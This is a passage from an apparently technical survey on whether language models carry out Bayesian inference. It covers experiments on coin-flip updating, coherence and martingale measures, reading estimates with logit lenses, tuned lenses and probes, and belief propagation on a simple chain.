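Averaging over samples approximates this sum. In 90% of samples the model writes B = 1 and then gives C = 1 a probability of 0.8, and in the other 10% it writes B = 0 and gives C = 1 a probability of 0.3. The average approaches 0.75 as the number of samples grows, though no single sample gives that value. This is why Prystawski and colleagues found that one or two samples gave a larger error than direct prediction, and that sampling did better only with more than three.

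The network therefore supplies the local probabilities, while the sum over B comes from sampling and averaging outside the network. The experiment is good evidence that the model's outputs contain the right local probabilities for exact inference, but not that its layers combine them.

The researchers report that when a model fails to give the true conditional probability, it tends to give the target's marginal instead. After training on the wrong neighbourhoods, direct predictions stayed near the marginals, at a mean squared distance of 0.02 to 0.03. But after local training the distance was about 0.115, as large as for pairs that the model predicted almost perfectly. This suggests that the direct predictions after local training depended on the observed variable, though not in quite the right way.

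The paper also proves a version of the result for chains in which training shows only adjacent pairs. The proof assumes a network *q* that minimises

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q),$$

where $H(p,q)$ is the usual cross-entropy on the training data and $H(u,q)$ is the cross-entropy on sequences drawn uniformly at random. The second term stands in for whatever makes a network give vague answers when it has no data. For adjacent variables, the best *q* is a mixture of the true conditional probability and the uniform distribution. For variables that never appear together, only the second term applies, and the best *q* is uniform.

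For example, let the mixture put a weight of 0.8 on the truth in the chain A → B → C. The network then gives B = 1 a probability of 0.82 after A = 1, instead of 0.9. It gives C = 1 a probability of 0.74 after B = 1 and 0.34 after B = 0. Going through B yields

$$0.82 \times 0.74 + 0.18 \times 0.34 = 0.668,$$

compared with a true value of 0.75 and a direct answer of 0.5. The squared error falls from 0.0625 to 0.0067.

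In general, the theorem says that the estimate through the intermediate variables is on average

$$\lambda\, p + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{k},$$

where *p* is the true probability, *k* is the number of values that a variable can take and $\lambda$ is the product of the weights on all the links. The squared bias is therefore $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of the direct answer. The advantage shrinks as the chain grows. With a weight of 0.8 per link, $\lambda$ is 0.64 for two links but only 0.11 for ten, and the squared bias is then just 20% lower than without any intermediate steps.

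The proof assumes that each link's probabilities also sum to one over the values of the *earlier* variable, but the theorem in the main text omits this assumption. Without it, the direct answer can be more accurate by chance. If B = 1 had a probability of 0.4 after A = 1, the true probability of C = 1 would be exactly 0.5. The uniform guess would then be exactly right, while the route through B would give 0.508. This flaw is minor because the experiments don't rely on the theorem, but it means that intermediate steps reduce bias in typical cases, not all cases.

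### Coin flips in pretrained language models

An experimenter can describe a simple random process in a pretrained language model's prompt and compare the model's predictions with the exact posterior for that process.

Biased coins are the simplest case. Let $\theta$ be the unknown probability of heads. If the prior for $\theta$ is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then after *h* heads and *t* tails the exact probability that the next flip is heads is

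$$\frac{\alpha + h}{\alpha + \beta + h + t}.$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like heads and tails seen before the experiment. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at the start, and two heads and eight tails give a posterior mean of 3/12 = 0.25. With $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$, a prior that leans towards heads, the same flips give 9/20 = 0.45. After 20 heads and 80 tails, the two posterior means are 0.21 and 0.25, so a bad prior matters less as the number of flips grows.

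In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested openly available models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 50 prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips.

Telling the models the coin's bias had little effect. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%. Showing the models example flips worked much better. As few as three flips brought their predictions significantly closer to the coin's true bias, though a gap remained even after 100.

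To follow the updates flip by flip, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. The standard formula did not fit the models' predictions well. A version that gradually forgets old flips fitted better, and in some cases almost perfectly. Before each new flip is added, it multiplies both counts by a number $\gamma$ below 1:

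$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + \mathbf{1}[\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + \mathbf{1}[\text{tails}].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, a flip from 20 steps ago counts for only 12% as much as the latest one.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the error comes from poor priors. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker result than a match with a posterior fixed in advance, because they fitted $\gamma$ to each model's own predictions. Forgetting is also not necessarily a mistake. The standard formula assumes that the coin's bias never changes, but in this experiment it did. After 38 heads and 12 tails followed by 12 heads and 38 tails, the standard formula gives 0.5, while the version with forgetting gives something near the correct 0.25. Weighting recent evidence more heavily may be reasonable for a model trained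 on text about a changing world. "The exact posterior" is well defined only if the experimenter's calculation and the model's predictions are based on the same assumed process.

### BayesBench

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested how seven chat models update over a conversation. The models, from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters and averaged them over rotations of the options, which cancels a simple preference for one letter.

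In the first task, the models were given 100 flips of a coin with a true bias of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, one flip per message, and had to predict the next flip. The estimates for the three coins moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. But small models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, and large models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 1.

Samanta and colleagues describe the second error as over-updating and connect it to other findings that chat training makes models overconfident. The wording of their prompt, "Predict the next flip", may also contribute. For a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads. A model that correctly estimates the bias as 0.75 but answers with the more likely side will put nearly all its probability on heads, which will look like an extreme estimate of the bias in the readout. Asking which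 of several numerical ranges contains the bias would help separate the two explanations.

The error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error in the probability of heads was 0.264 with one flip per message, 0.153 with ten per message and 0.182 with all 100 in a single message. The exact posterior is the same in all three cases, so the format alone changed the average error by as much as 0.11. Larger models were less sensitive to the format.

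#### Inferring a user's type

In the second task, a model had to infer a hidden variable and use it to predict something else. Samanta and colleagues fitted four types of film viewer to MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. They gave the model the share of viewers in each type and the type's average rating for each of 50 films, replacing titles and genres with labels such as "Item 14" and "Feature D". They then gave the model one user's ratings of those films, one at a time, and asked which type the user was and how the user would rate one further film.

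The exact posterior for the type comes from Bayes' theorem, and the exact prediction is the average of the types' rating distributions, weighted by that posterior. This table shows the average total variation distance from each, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | User type | Rating of the further film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.614 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.613 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.558 | 0.498 |
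| Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.397 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.473 | 0.657 |
| Llama 70B | 0.454 | 0.530 |

Larger models were generally better at inferring the type, but even the best was far from the exact posterior. Giving all four types equal probability would score 0.75 when the posterior puts all its probability on one. Larger models mostly did worse on the rating. The paper interprets this as a gap between inferring hidden structure and using it.

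There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, the prompt left the further film out of the type descriptions so that the models couldn't look up the answer, but the exact prediction uses each type's true rating distribution for that film. Even a model that inferred the type perfectly would have to guess from the feature labels how that type would rate the film, so we shouldn't expect it to match the exact prediction. Samanta and colleagues say that their reference has more information than the models and that some gap is expected. But this omission affects only the rating, which is where they find the problem.

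Second, the score penalizes a model for putting all its probability on the most likely answer. Suppose the exact probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that gives each rating 0.2 is at a distance of 0.25, while a model that correctly picks four stars as the most likely rating but gives it a probability of 1 is at 0.65. These figures are close to the best and worst scores in the rating column. The penalty is much smaller on the type question, because after enough ratings the exact posterior also puts nearly all its probability on one type. If larger models are more inclined to put all their probability on one answer, they could score better on types and worse on ratings without being any worse at using what they have inferred.

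Several models predicted ratings better when told which type they had judged most likely, but the gains were small and uneven. If the models' only problem was applying a type they had already inferred, one would expect this hint to help more.

#### Newer models

*BayesBench* covers models that were about two years old when it came out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports similar results for models from a wider range of release years, in two environments where a model runs experiments to identify a hidden truth. The KL divergence between the exact posterior and the models' estimates was large after only a few experiments. Using the models' estimates instead of exact ones lowered the final success rate by at least 30%.

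Letting the models reason before they gave their estimates greatly reduced the difference in success for all of them, and Gemma-4-31B-it then matched the exact reasoner. Intermediate steps also helped on Bayesian networks.

### Testing coherence when the posterior is unknown

Most questions have no known posterior, but some requirements apply to any set of probabilities. The third and fourth tasks in *BayesBench* use one such requirement. In one task, a simulated patient describes the same symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, or plays them down. The case is equally urgent each time, so a model's estimate should ideally not depend on the style.

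Bayes' theorem provides a more general requirement. For two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence *x*, it says that

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}} \;=\; \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}.$$

One can read all of these probabilities from a language model. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, did so in separate prompts, so that the model never saw its earlier answers. In one of their examples, the hypotheses are authors and the evidence is a statement about taste:

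1. For the prior, they record the probability of each name after "My favourite author is".
2. For the likelihood, they fill in one name, add "I prefer reading" and record the probability of "subtle irony".
3. For the posterior, they put the statement about irony first and record the probability of each name again.

Suppose a model makes Jane Austen 1.5 times as likely as Charles Dickens before the evidence, and "subtle irony" three times as likely after Austen's name as after Dickens's. Given that phrase as evidence, Austen should become 4.5 times as likely as Dickens, an update of log 3 = 1.10 in natural logarithms. If the model makes Austen only 2.4 times as likely, the observed update is log(2.4/1.5) = 0.47, which has the right sign but is less than half the expected size.

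The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many such cases. Imran and colleagues computed it over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation, using pretrained-only models with up to about 15 billion parameters. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is how much the observed update grows when the expected one grows by 1.

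| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so larger models' updates tended to be more coherent. But every slope was below 0.5, while a perfectly coherent model would have a slope of 1. The coefficient doesn't reflect this gap because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. A model whose updates were always 40% of the right size would still have a coefficient of 1.

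The low slopes may partly come from measurement error. The likelihood of a long phrase is a product of many token probabilities, each of which can be off for reasons unrelated to authors, such as awkward phrasing. If these errors vary as much as the true expected updates, the slope halves even for a model that updates perfectly. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for less probable evidence, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

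Using a correlation avoids a problem with the obvious alternative, averaging the squared difference between the two updates. A model that always gives every token the same probability would get a perfect score of zero on that measure, because its expected and observed updates are both always zero.

#### Coherent and wrong

A model can also be fully coherent, respond strongly to evidence and still be wrong. Imagine a model of the chain A → B → C that has the probabilities of C = 1 the wrong way round: 0.3 if B is 1 and 0.8 if B is 0. Starting from the correct prior of 0.26 for B = 1, it observes C = 1 and calculates

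$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.3}{0.26 \times 0.3 + 0.74 \times 0.8} = 0.116.$$

The model's expected update is log(0.3/0.8) = −0.98, which matches its observed update. It would be just as consistent on any other evidence, so its coherence coefficient and slope would both be 1. But the correct posterior is 0.484, and the model lowered the probability of B when the evidence should have raised it.

Coherence therefore can't replace a known posterior, but checking for it can expose problems. If the probabilities in the three prompts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong or the prompts did not measure the same thing.

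Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They used multiple-choice questions in which any option counts as correct, so that being good at solving problems gave a model no advantage. Larger size alone did not improve this kind of consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with this extra training also made more logical errors, so consistent beliefs and consistent text seem to be partly separate.

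*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coherence coefficient to games with hidden information, using a model of what the players observe to calculate the expected updates. In the early rounds, the language models' internal estimates followed Bayes' theorem considerably better than the estimates they stated, but the updates became less Bayesian as the games went on.

### Can one predict the next estimate from the present one?

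The chain also illustrates the martingale property, which says that a rational reasoner's present estimate equals the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by probability. The probability of B = 1 starts at 0.26. It rises to 0.484 if C turns out to be 1, which has probability 0.43, and falls to 0.091 if C turns out to be 0, which has probability 0.57. The weighted average is 0.43 × 0.484 + 0.57 × 0.091 = 0.26, the starting value.

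*Martingale Score* turns this property into a measurement. For many questions, it takes a model's estimate *b* before some reasoning and the change $\Delta b$ afterwards, and fits a straight line:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \text{error}.$$

The score is the slope $\beta_1$. If the property holds, it should be zero on average. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions, and its estimates then change by −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. To get the slope, one multiplies each starting value's distance from the mean of 0.5 by the corresponding change, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared distances:

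$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.018 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.018}{0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09} = \frac{0.04}{0.20} = 0.2.$$

High estimates went up and low ones went down. The paper calls this *belief entrenchment*, a tendency to move further towards an existing view.

The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with three different system prompts. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from peer review of machine-learning papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, produced the estimates by reading each reasoning step and rating how confident it sounded from 0 to 1, so the estimates were not token probabilities.

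With chains of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for peer review and 0.103 for the forum questions. These are scores per reasoning step, so the effect can add up over a long chain. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. If the judge happens to rate the first step too high, the next rating will tend to be lower, which reduces the slope. The judge could still have a systematic bias, such as rating confidence higher the longer a text argues for one side, though other judge models and two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o.

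On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. The paper did not establish the same link for peer review.

A positive score does not always indicate entrenchment, however. The average of later estimates equals the present one only if evidence turns up as often as the reasoner expects. An underconfident model might assign 0.6 to statements that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to statements that are true 20% of the time. If it is then given conclusive evidence, its estimates move to 1 or 0. The average change is +0.2 for the first group and −0.2 for the second, which gives a score of 2. The score is positive because the starting estimates were underconfident, even though the model responded to the evidence perfectly.

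Conversely, a model whose estimates never change gets a perfect score, because $\Delta b$ is always zero and so is the slope. This holds however wrong the estimates are and whatever evidence the model is given.

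## How are estimates read from a layer's activations?

Prompt extension always runs the whole network. To get an estimate from layer 5 of 12, one has to convert that layer's residual stream vector at one position into probabilities. The *logit lens* feeds the vector to the network's own output step. The *tuned lens* first applies a correction learned for that layer. A *probe* replaces the output step with a small model trained by the experimenter. Both lenses give probabilities for tokens, while a probe can give them for any variable the experimenter can label.

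### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix, the reading is

$$q_\ell^{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right),$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that normally follows the last layer. The last layer's vector equals $h_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add, so the logit lens gives the prediction the network would make if the later layers added nothing.

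In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the readings often went from nonsense to plausible words and then to the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers.

This method isn't guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, but applying the output matrix to the earlier vectors would then give meaningless results. The post suggests that real networks mostly keep the same coordinates across layers because each layer adds to the existing vector and because training favours small weights.

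*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the average reading over many texts and the average final prediction was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

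A bias that large violates the martingale property. If the lens underestimates the probability of "the" at layer 10 on average, the later rise comes from the lens and isn't evidence that the network has learned something about the text.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, with the network itself frozen:

$$q_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right).$$

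The matrix can undo a rotation, and the vector can approximate what the later layers add on average. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the network's final prediction and the reading, $\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,q_\ell^{\text{tuned}})\right]$.

The tuned lens is therefore trained to match the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the network's final output gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, a perfect tuned lens also gives it 0.9. Because the correct answers aren't used in training, the lens isn't rewarded for learning facts that the network lacks.

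But the lens can still add guesses about the network's final prediction. If a layer contains nothing useful, the best reading is the average of the final predictions. Suppose those predictions always give "the" 0.4 and give the remaining 0.6 to one of Paris, Rome or Tokyo, each equally often. The average is then 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each city, so the lens would show "the" as the top guess, although the network's final prediction always ranks a city first.

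*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) claims that language models start with statistical guesses and then refine them. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens that a tuned lens read from the first layer, but only about 33% of the model's final predictions. Nearly 80% of those early readings changed by the end. A tuned lens would produce much the same pattern if the first layer contained little information. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues ran checks on the lens and concluded that the pattern does reflect the early layers, but the readings alone couldn't establish this.

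Their evidence about multiple-choice questions is stronger because it includes a test that doesn't use the lens. According to the tuned lens, the valid options reached the top ranks by about the middle of the network, and the later layers chose between them. The researchers also took a vector from a question about sentiment and put it into an exam question at the same layer. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened at about the layer the lens had indicated.

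Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the network. They found the directions in the vector that mattered most to the lens, erased them one at a time, and measured the effect on the network's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the network had a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Probes

A linear probe for a variable *z* computes

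$$r(z \mid h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

with *W* and *b* trained on examples. A non-linear probe puts a small neural network in place of the single linear step. The experimenter chooses the target, which can be the true value of *z* in each example or, if the generating process is known, the whole exact posterior.

Training on true values also leads towards a posterior. By the same argument as for next-token prediction, the best possible probe outputs $P(z \mid h_\ell)$. Since the context *c* determines the vector,

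$$P(z \mid h_\ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(z \mid c) \mid h_\ell\right],$$

which is the average of the exact posteriors over all contexts that lead to that vector. If every context has its own vector, this is simply the exact posterior. An unlimited probe could then always succeed, by working out the context from the vector and doing the inference itself. That is why researchers usually keep probes simple.

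However, a linear probe can do some inference itself. Suppose two sensors each report the value of a yes/no variable correctly 80% of the time, and both values are equally likely beforehand. Each report of "yes" multiplies the odds by 4, so two give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and a linear probe can do that addition. If the network only stores the two reports separately, the probe can still output 0.941 even though no layer has combined them.

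Probes can also memorise. For example, a probe for parts of speech might learn a list of words and their labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how researchers check for this by comparing the probe with one trained on random labels for each word.

Conversely, a probe can miss information that is spread over several positions, encoded in a way that a linear map can't extract, or too hard to learn from the available data. The near-chance probes on Gemma-3 27B in *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* were trained on only 500 independent questions, while each vector had about 5,000 numbers. With so few questions, a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly by chance. A strong penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting but can also suppress a weak signal.

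### Two belief states with the same next token

Consider a process that picks a hidden value Z, 0 or 1, with equal probability. It prints R or L, then two dots, and finally the value of Z. If Z is 1, the first letter is R with probability 0.9, and if Z is 0, it is R with probability 0.1. Now stop after the first dot:

| Text so far | Correct next token | Exact probability that Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
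| `R .` | a dot, with probability 1 | 0.9 |
| `L .` | a dot, with probability 1 | 0.1 |

An ideal network makes the same final prediction in both cases, so training pushes the tuned lens to give the same reading for both at every layer. The logit lens also gives identical readings at the last layer. At earlier layers its readings might differ, perhaps with a little more probability on "1" after R, but nothing would make that probability equal 0.9. A probe trained on the posterior of Z can output 0.9 and 0.1 if the activation vectors differ between the two cases.

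Whether the probe succeeds can depend on which token's activations it reads. At the first letter, it would succeed even on an untrained network, because R and L have different vectors before training. At the first dot, the input token is the same in both texts, so the probe can succeed only if attention has brought in information about the letter. Training doesn't require this, since the network can attend to the letter from the second dot, just before it has to predict Z. The probe might therefore fail at the first dot even if every prediction the network makes is perfect.

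A lens can also predict later tokens. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well a single vector from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, predicts the model's output beyond the next token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the next two tokens are "New" and "York". A linear map from the vector to the final-layer vector at the later position got the second token right 29.2% of the time. Inserting the vector into an unrelated prompt optimised for this purpose and running the remaining layers raised this to 48.4%.

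However, this second method also gave the network the actual next token. The network could therefore use "New" to predict "York", so the 48.4% accuracy doesn't measure what one vector contains alone. The vector still contributed a good deal, since the accuracy was more than double that of a baseline that predicts each token from the previous one.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a *Jacobian lens*, which replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix with the average effect of a small change in $h_\ell$ on the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, this lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither was the next token. The tuned lens tended to miss such unwritten steps and show the output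 instead, as expected from its training target. The Jacobian lens may not work on every model. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that it scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 GPT-2 layers tested.

### When can a probe read the sub-answers of an arithmetic problem?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used linear probes to find out when a model has worked out each part of a calculation. Their hardest problems looked like this:

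```
A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?
```

After seeing three worked examples, the model wrote a chain of thought in the same format, with the results in the order C = 3, B = 5, A = 6. Every value was a single digit. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others. No equation appeared in both sets. They counted a variable as readable once the best layer's probe exceeded 90% accuracy, so the summary scores show when a value became readable but not in which layer.

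For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on these problems were:

| Variable | Steps needed | Best accuracy before the chain | Best accuracy during the chain | First readable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | "C = 3" |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | "B = 5" |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | "A = 6" |

Each value became readable only in the equation that stated it. The same was true of every calculated value the model needed in the four easier types of problem. One type included an equation irrelevant to the answer, and the probes never read its result with more than 44% accuracy. Nine models from four families followed the same pattern on two-step problems.

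A value became readable only when the model had already written it or was about to. Just before "5" appears in the text, the last layers have to contain "5" as the next token, and the logit lens might well have found it there too. The accuracies measured before the chain are more informative. The 18% for A is not far above the 10% expected from guessing digits at random, so these models had not worked out the final answer while reading the problem.

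It is harder to say what the 50.6% for C means. The model may have done the sum in about half of the cases, but the probe may also have done it. If a vector encodes two digits *x* and *y* as magnitudes, a linear probe can give each candidate answer *k* the score

$$k(x+y) - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2,$$

which is highest at $k = x + y$. Keeping the training and test equations separate doesn't prevent this, because the formula works for any digits. The problems also included subtractions, which need a different formula, so a probe that always added would get many of them wrong. That could explain an accuracy of around one half, although Kudo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

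Kudo and colleagues tested with *activation patching* whether the model used the information the probes decoded. This method saves some of the model's vectors from a run on a second problem and inserts them into a run on the first. If the output changes to the second problem's answer, the inserted vectors influenced it. The researchers used two-step problems and replaced the vectors for one equation in four layers at a time.

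In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing vectors in the chain often changed the final answer, but replacing vectors in the problem statement had little effect. For example, the sub-answer "B = 5" depended on the equation "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the chain. Replacing the vectors for the same equation in the problem statement changed almost nothing, even though a probe could read B's value there about half the time. Some other model families showed a weak effect.

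These tests show, as the probes couldn't, that when the model wrote B's value, it hardly relied on whatever the problem statement's vectors contained about B. But the researchers kept the text of the chain fixed, so the model could still work from "B = 2 + 3" there after they had patched the earlier copy. The result therefore shows which copy the model follows when the two disagree, but not that it would ignore the earlier copy if it had no other.

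When Llama3.2-3B gave a wrong answer, the probes had often read the correct value at an earlier step, so the information was present but did not reach the output.

### Information present and information used

A successful linear probe shows that information about a variable is in a form the network could easily use. Attention and feed-forward layers both begin by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix, so they can extract whatever a linear probe can, but the probe doesn't show that they do. In the example with the two dots, a probe might give 0.9 for Z at the first dot while the network predicts Z by attending directly to the letter R. Erasing the information at the dot would then ruin the probe's estimate but leave the prediction unchanged.

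In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets. After `([{}`, for example, two brackets are still open, and the next closing bracket has to be `]`. A linear probe could estimate the number of open brackets, with a correlation of about 0.67 on harder versions of the task, but removing the directions it used did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

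When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the decoded directions did help attention find the right bracket, so we can't conclude that the network had no use for the number of open brackets. Whether information counts as "used" can depend on where the experimenter removes it.

A network may use a variable even when a probe reads it poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that vectors in the middle layers influenced the answer although linear probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from vectors in the same image regions, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer.

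## What would belief propagation inside a transformer look like?

A probe can find an exact posterior in a layer's activations without showing how the network computed it. One candidate is belief propagation, which works in stages that each produce specific values. If a transformer ran one stage per layer, an experimenter could predict what a perfect readout would show at each layer.

### Factor graphs and messages

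A *factor graph* shows how a joint distribution splits into parts. It has one node for each variable and one for each *factor*, which is a function of a few of the variables. A line joins each factor to every variable it depends on, and the joint distribution is proportional to the product of all the factors. For the chain A → B → C, once someone has observed C = 1, the product is

$$P(a,b,c \mid C{=}1) \;\propto\; f_1(a)\, f_2(a,b)\, f_3(b,c)\, f_4(c),$$

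where $f_1$ is P(a), $f_2$ is P(b | a), $f_3$ is P(c | b), and $f_4$ is 1 if c = 1 and 0 otherwise.

Belief propagation, also called the sum-product algorithm, sends messages along the lines in both directions. A message is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each value of the variable at one end of the line. Write $N(x)$ for the factors that touch variable *x*, and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the other variables of factor *f*. The messages are

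$$\nu_{x\to f}(x) = \prod_{g\in N(x)\setminus f} \hat\nu_{g\to x}(x), \qquad \hat\nu_{f\to x}(x) = \sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n} f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)\prod_{j=1}^n \nu_{y_j\to f}(y_j),$$

and the estimate for *x* is the product of everything that arrives there, rescaled to sum to one:

$$b(x) \;\propto\; \prod_{g\in N(x)} \hat\nu_{g\to x}(x).$$

The products combine evidence from different directions, and the sums remove the variables in between. The first equation leaves the message from factor *f* out of the product, so a variable never sends back to *f* what *f* has just sent it. On a tree, this ensures that each piece of evidence counts exactly once.

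### The chain solved by messages

Each factor in the chain joins at most two variables, so we can merge the two kinds of message into one that goes directly from a variable to its neighbour. To compute a message, the sender multiplies together its own factor, the factor on the link, and the messages from its neighbours other than the recipient, then sums over its own values. We write each message as a pair, with the number for the value 1 first and the number for 0 second. All messages start at (1, 1), and in each round every variable sends a message to each of its neighbours, using the messages from the previous round.

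In round 1, C sends B the message (0.8, 0.3), the probability of the observation given each value of B. A sends B the message (0.26, 0.74). Multiplying the two gives (0.208, 0.222), so B's estimate is 0.208/0.430 = 0.484, which is already exact. But B had received nothing when the round began, so its message to A is (0.9 + 0.1, 0.1 + 0.9) = (1, 1), and A's estimate stays at 0.2.

In round 2, B passes on the evidence from C:

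$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3 = 0.75, \qquad 0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.3 = 0.35.$$

A multiplies (0.75, 0.35) by its prior (0.2, 0.8) and gets (0.15, 0.28), which rescales to (0.349, 0.651). Further rounds change nothing. These are the same numbers that enumeration gave, but computing them didn't require the table of eight rows.

Leaving out the recipient's own message makes a large difference. If B sent A its full estimate, including the message it had received from A, B's message would be (0.209, 0.221) and A's estimate would be 0.192. Observing C = 1 should raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.349, but the faulty algorithm lowers it because B sends A's prior back and the algorithm counts it as new evidence.

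### What should a readout show at each layer?

Suppose that layer *t* of a transformer performs round *t*. A longer chain shows the pattern better. Take five yes/no variables in a row, where $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each later variable copies the one before it with probability 0.9. Someone observes $X_5 = 1$. The probability that each other variable is 1 then develops as follows:

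| After round | $X_4$ | $X_3$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.705 |

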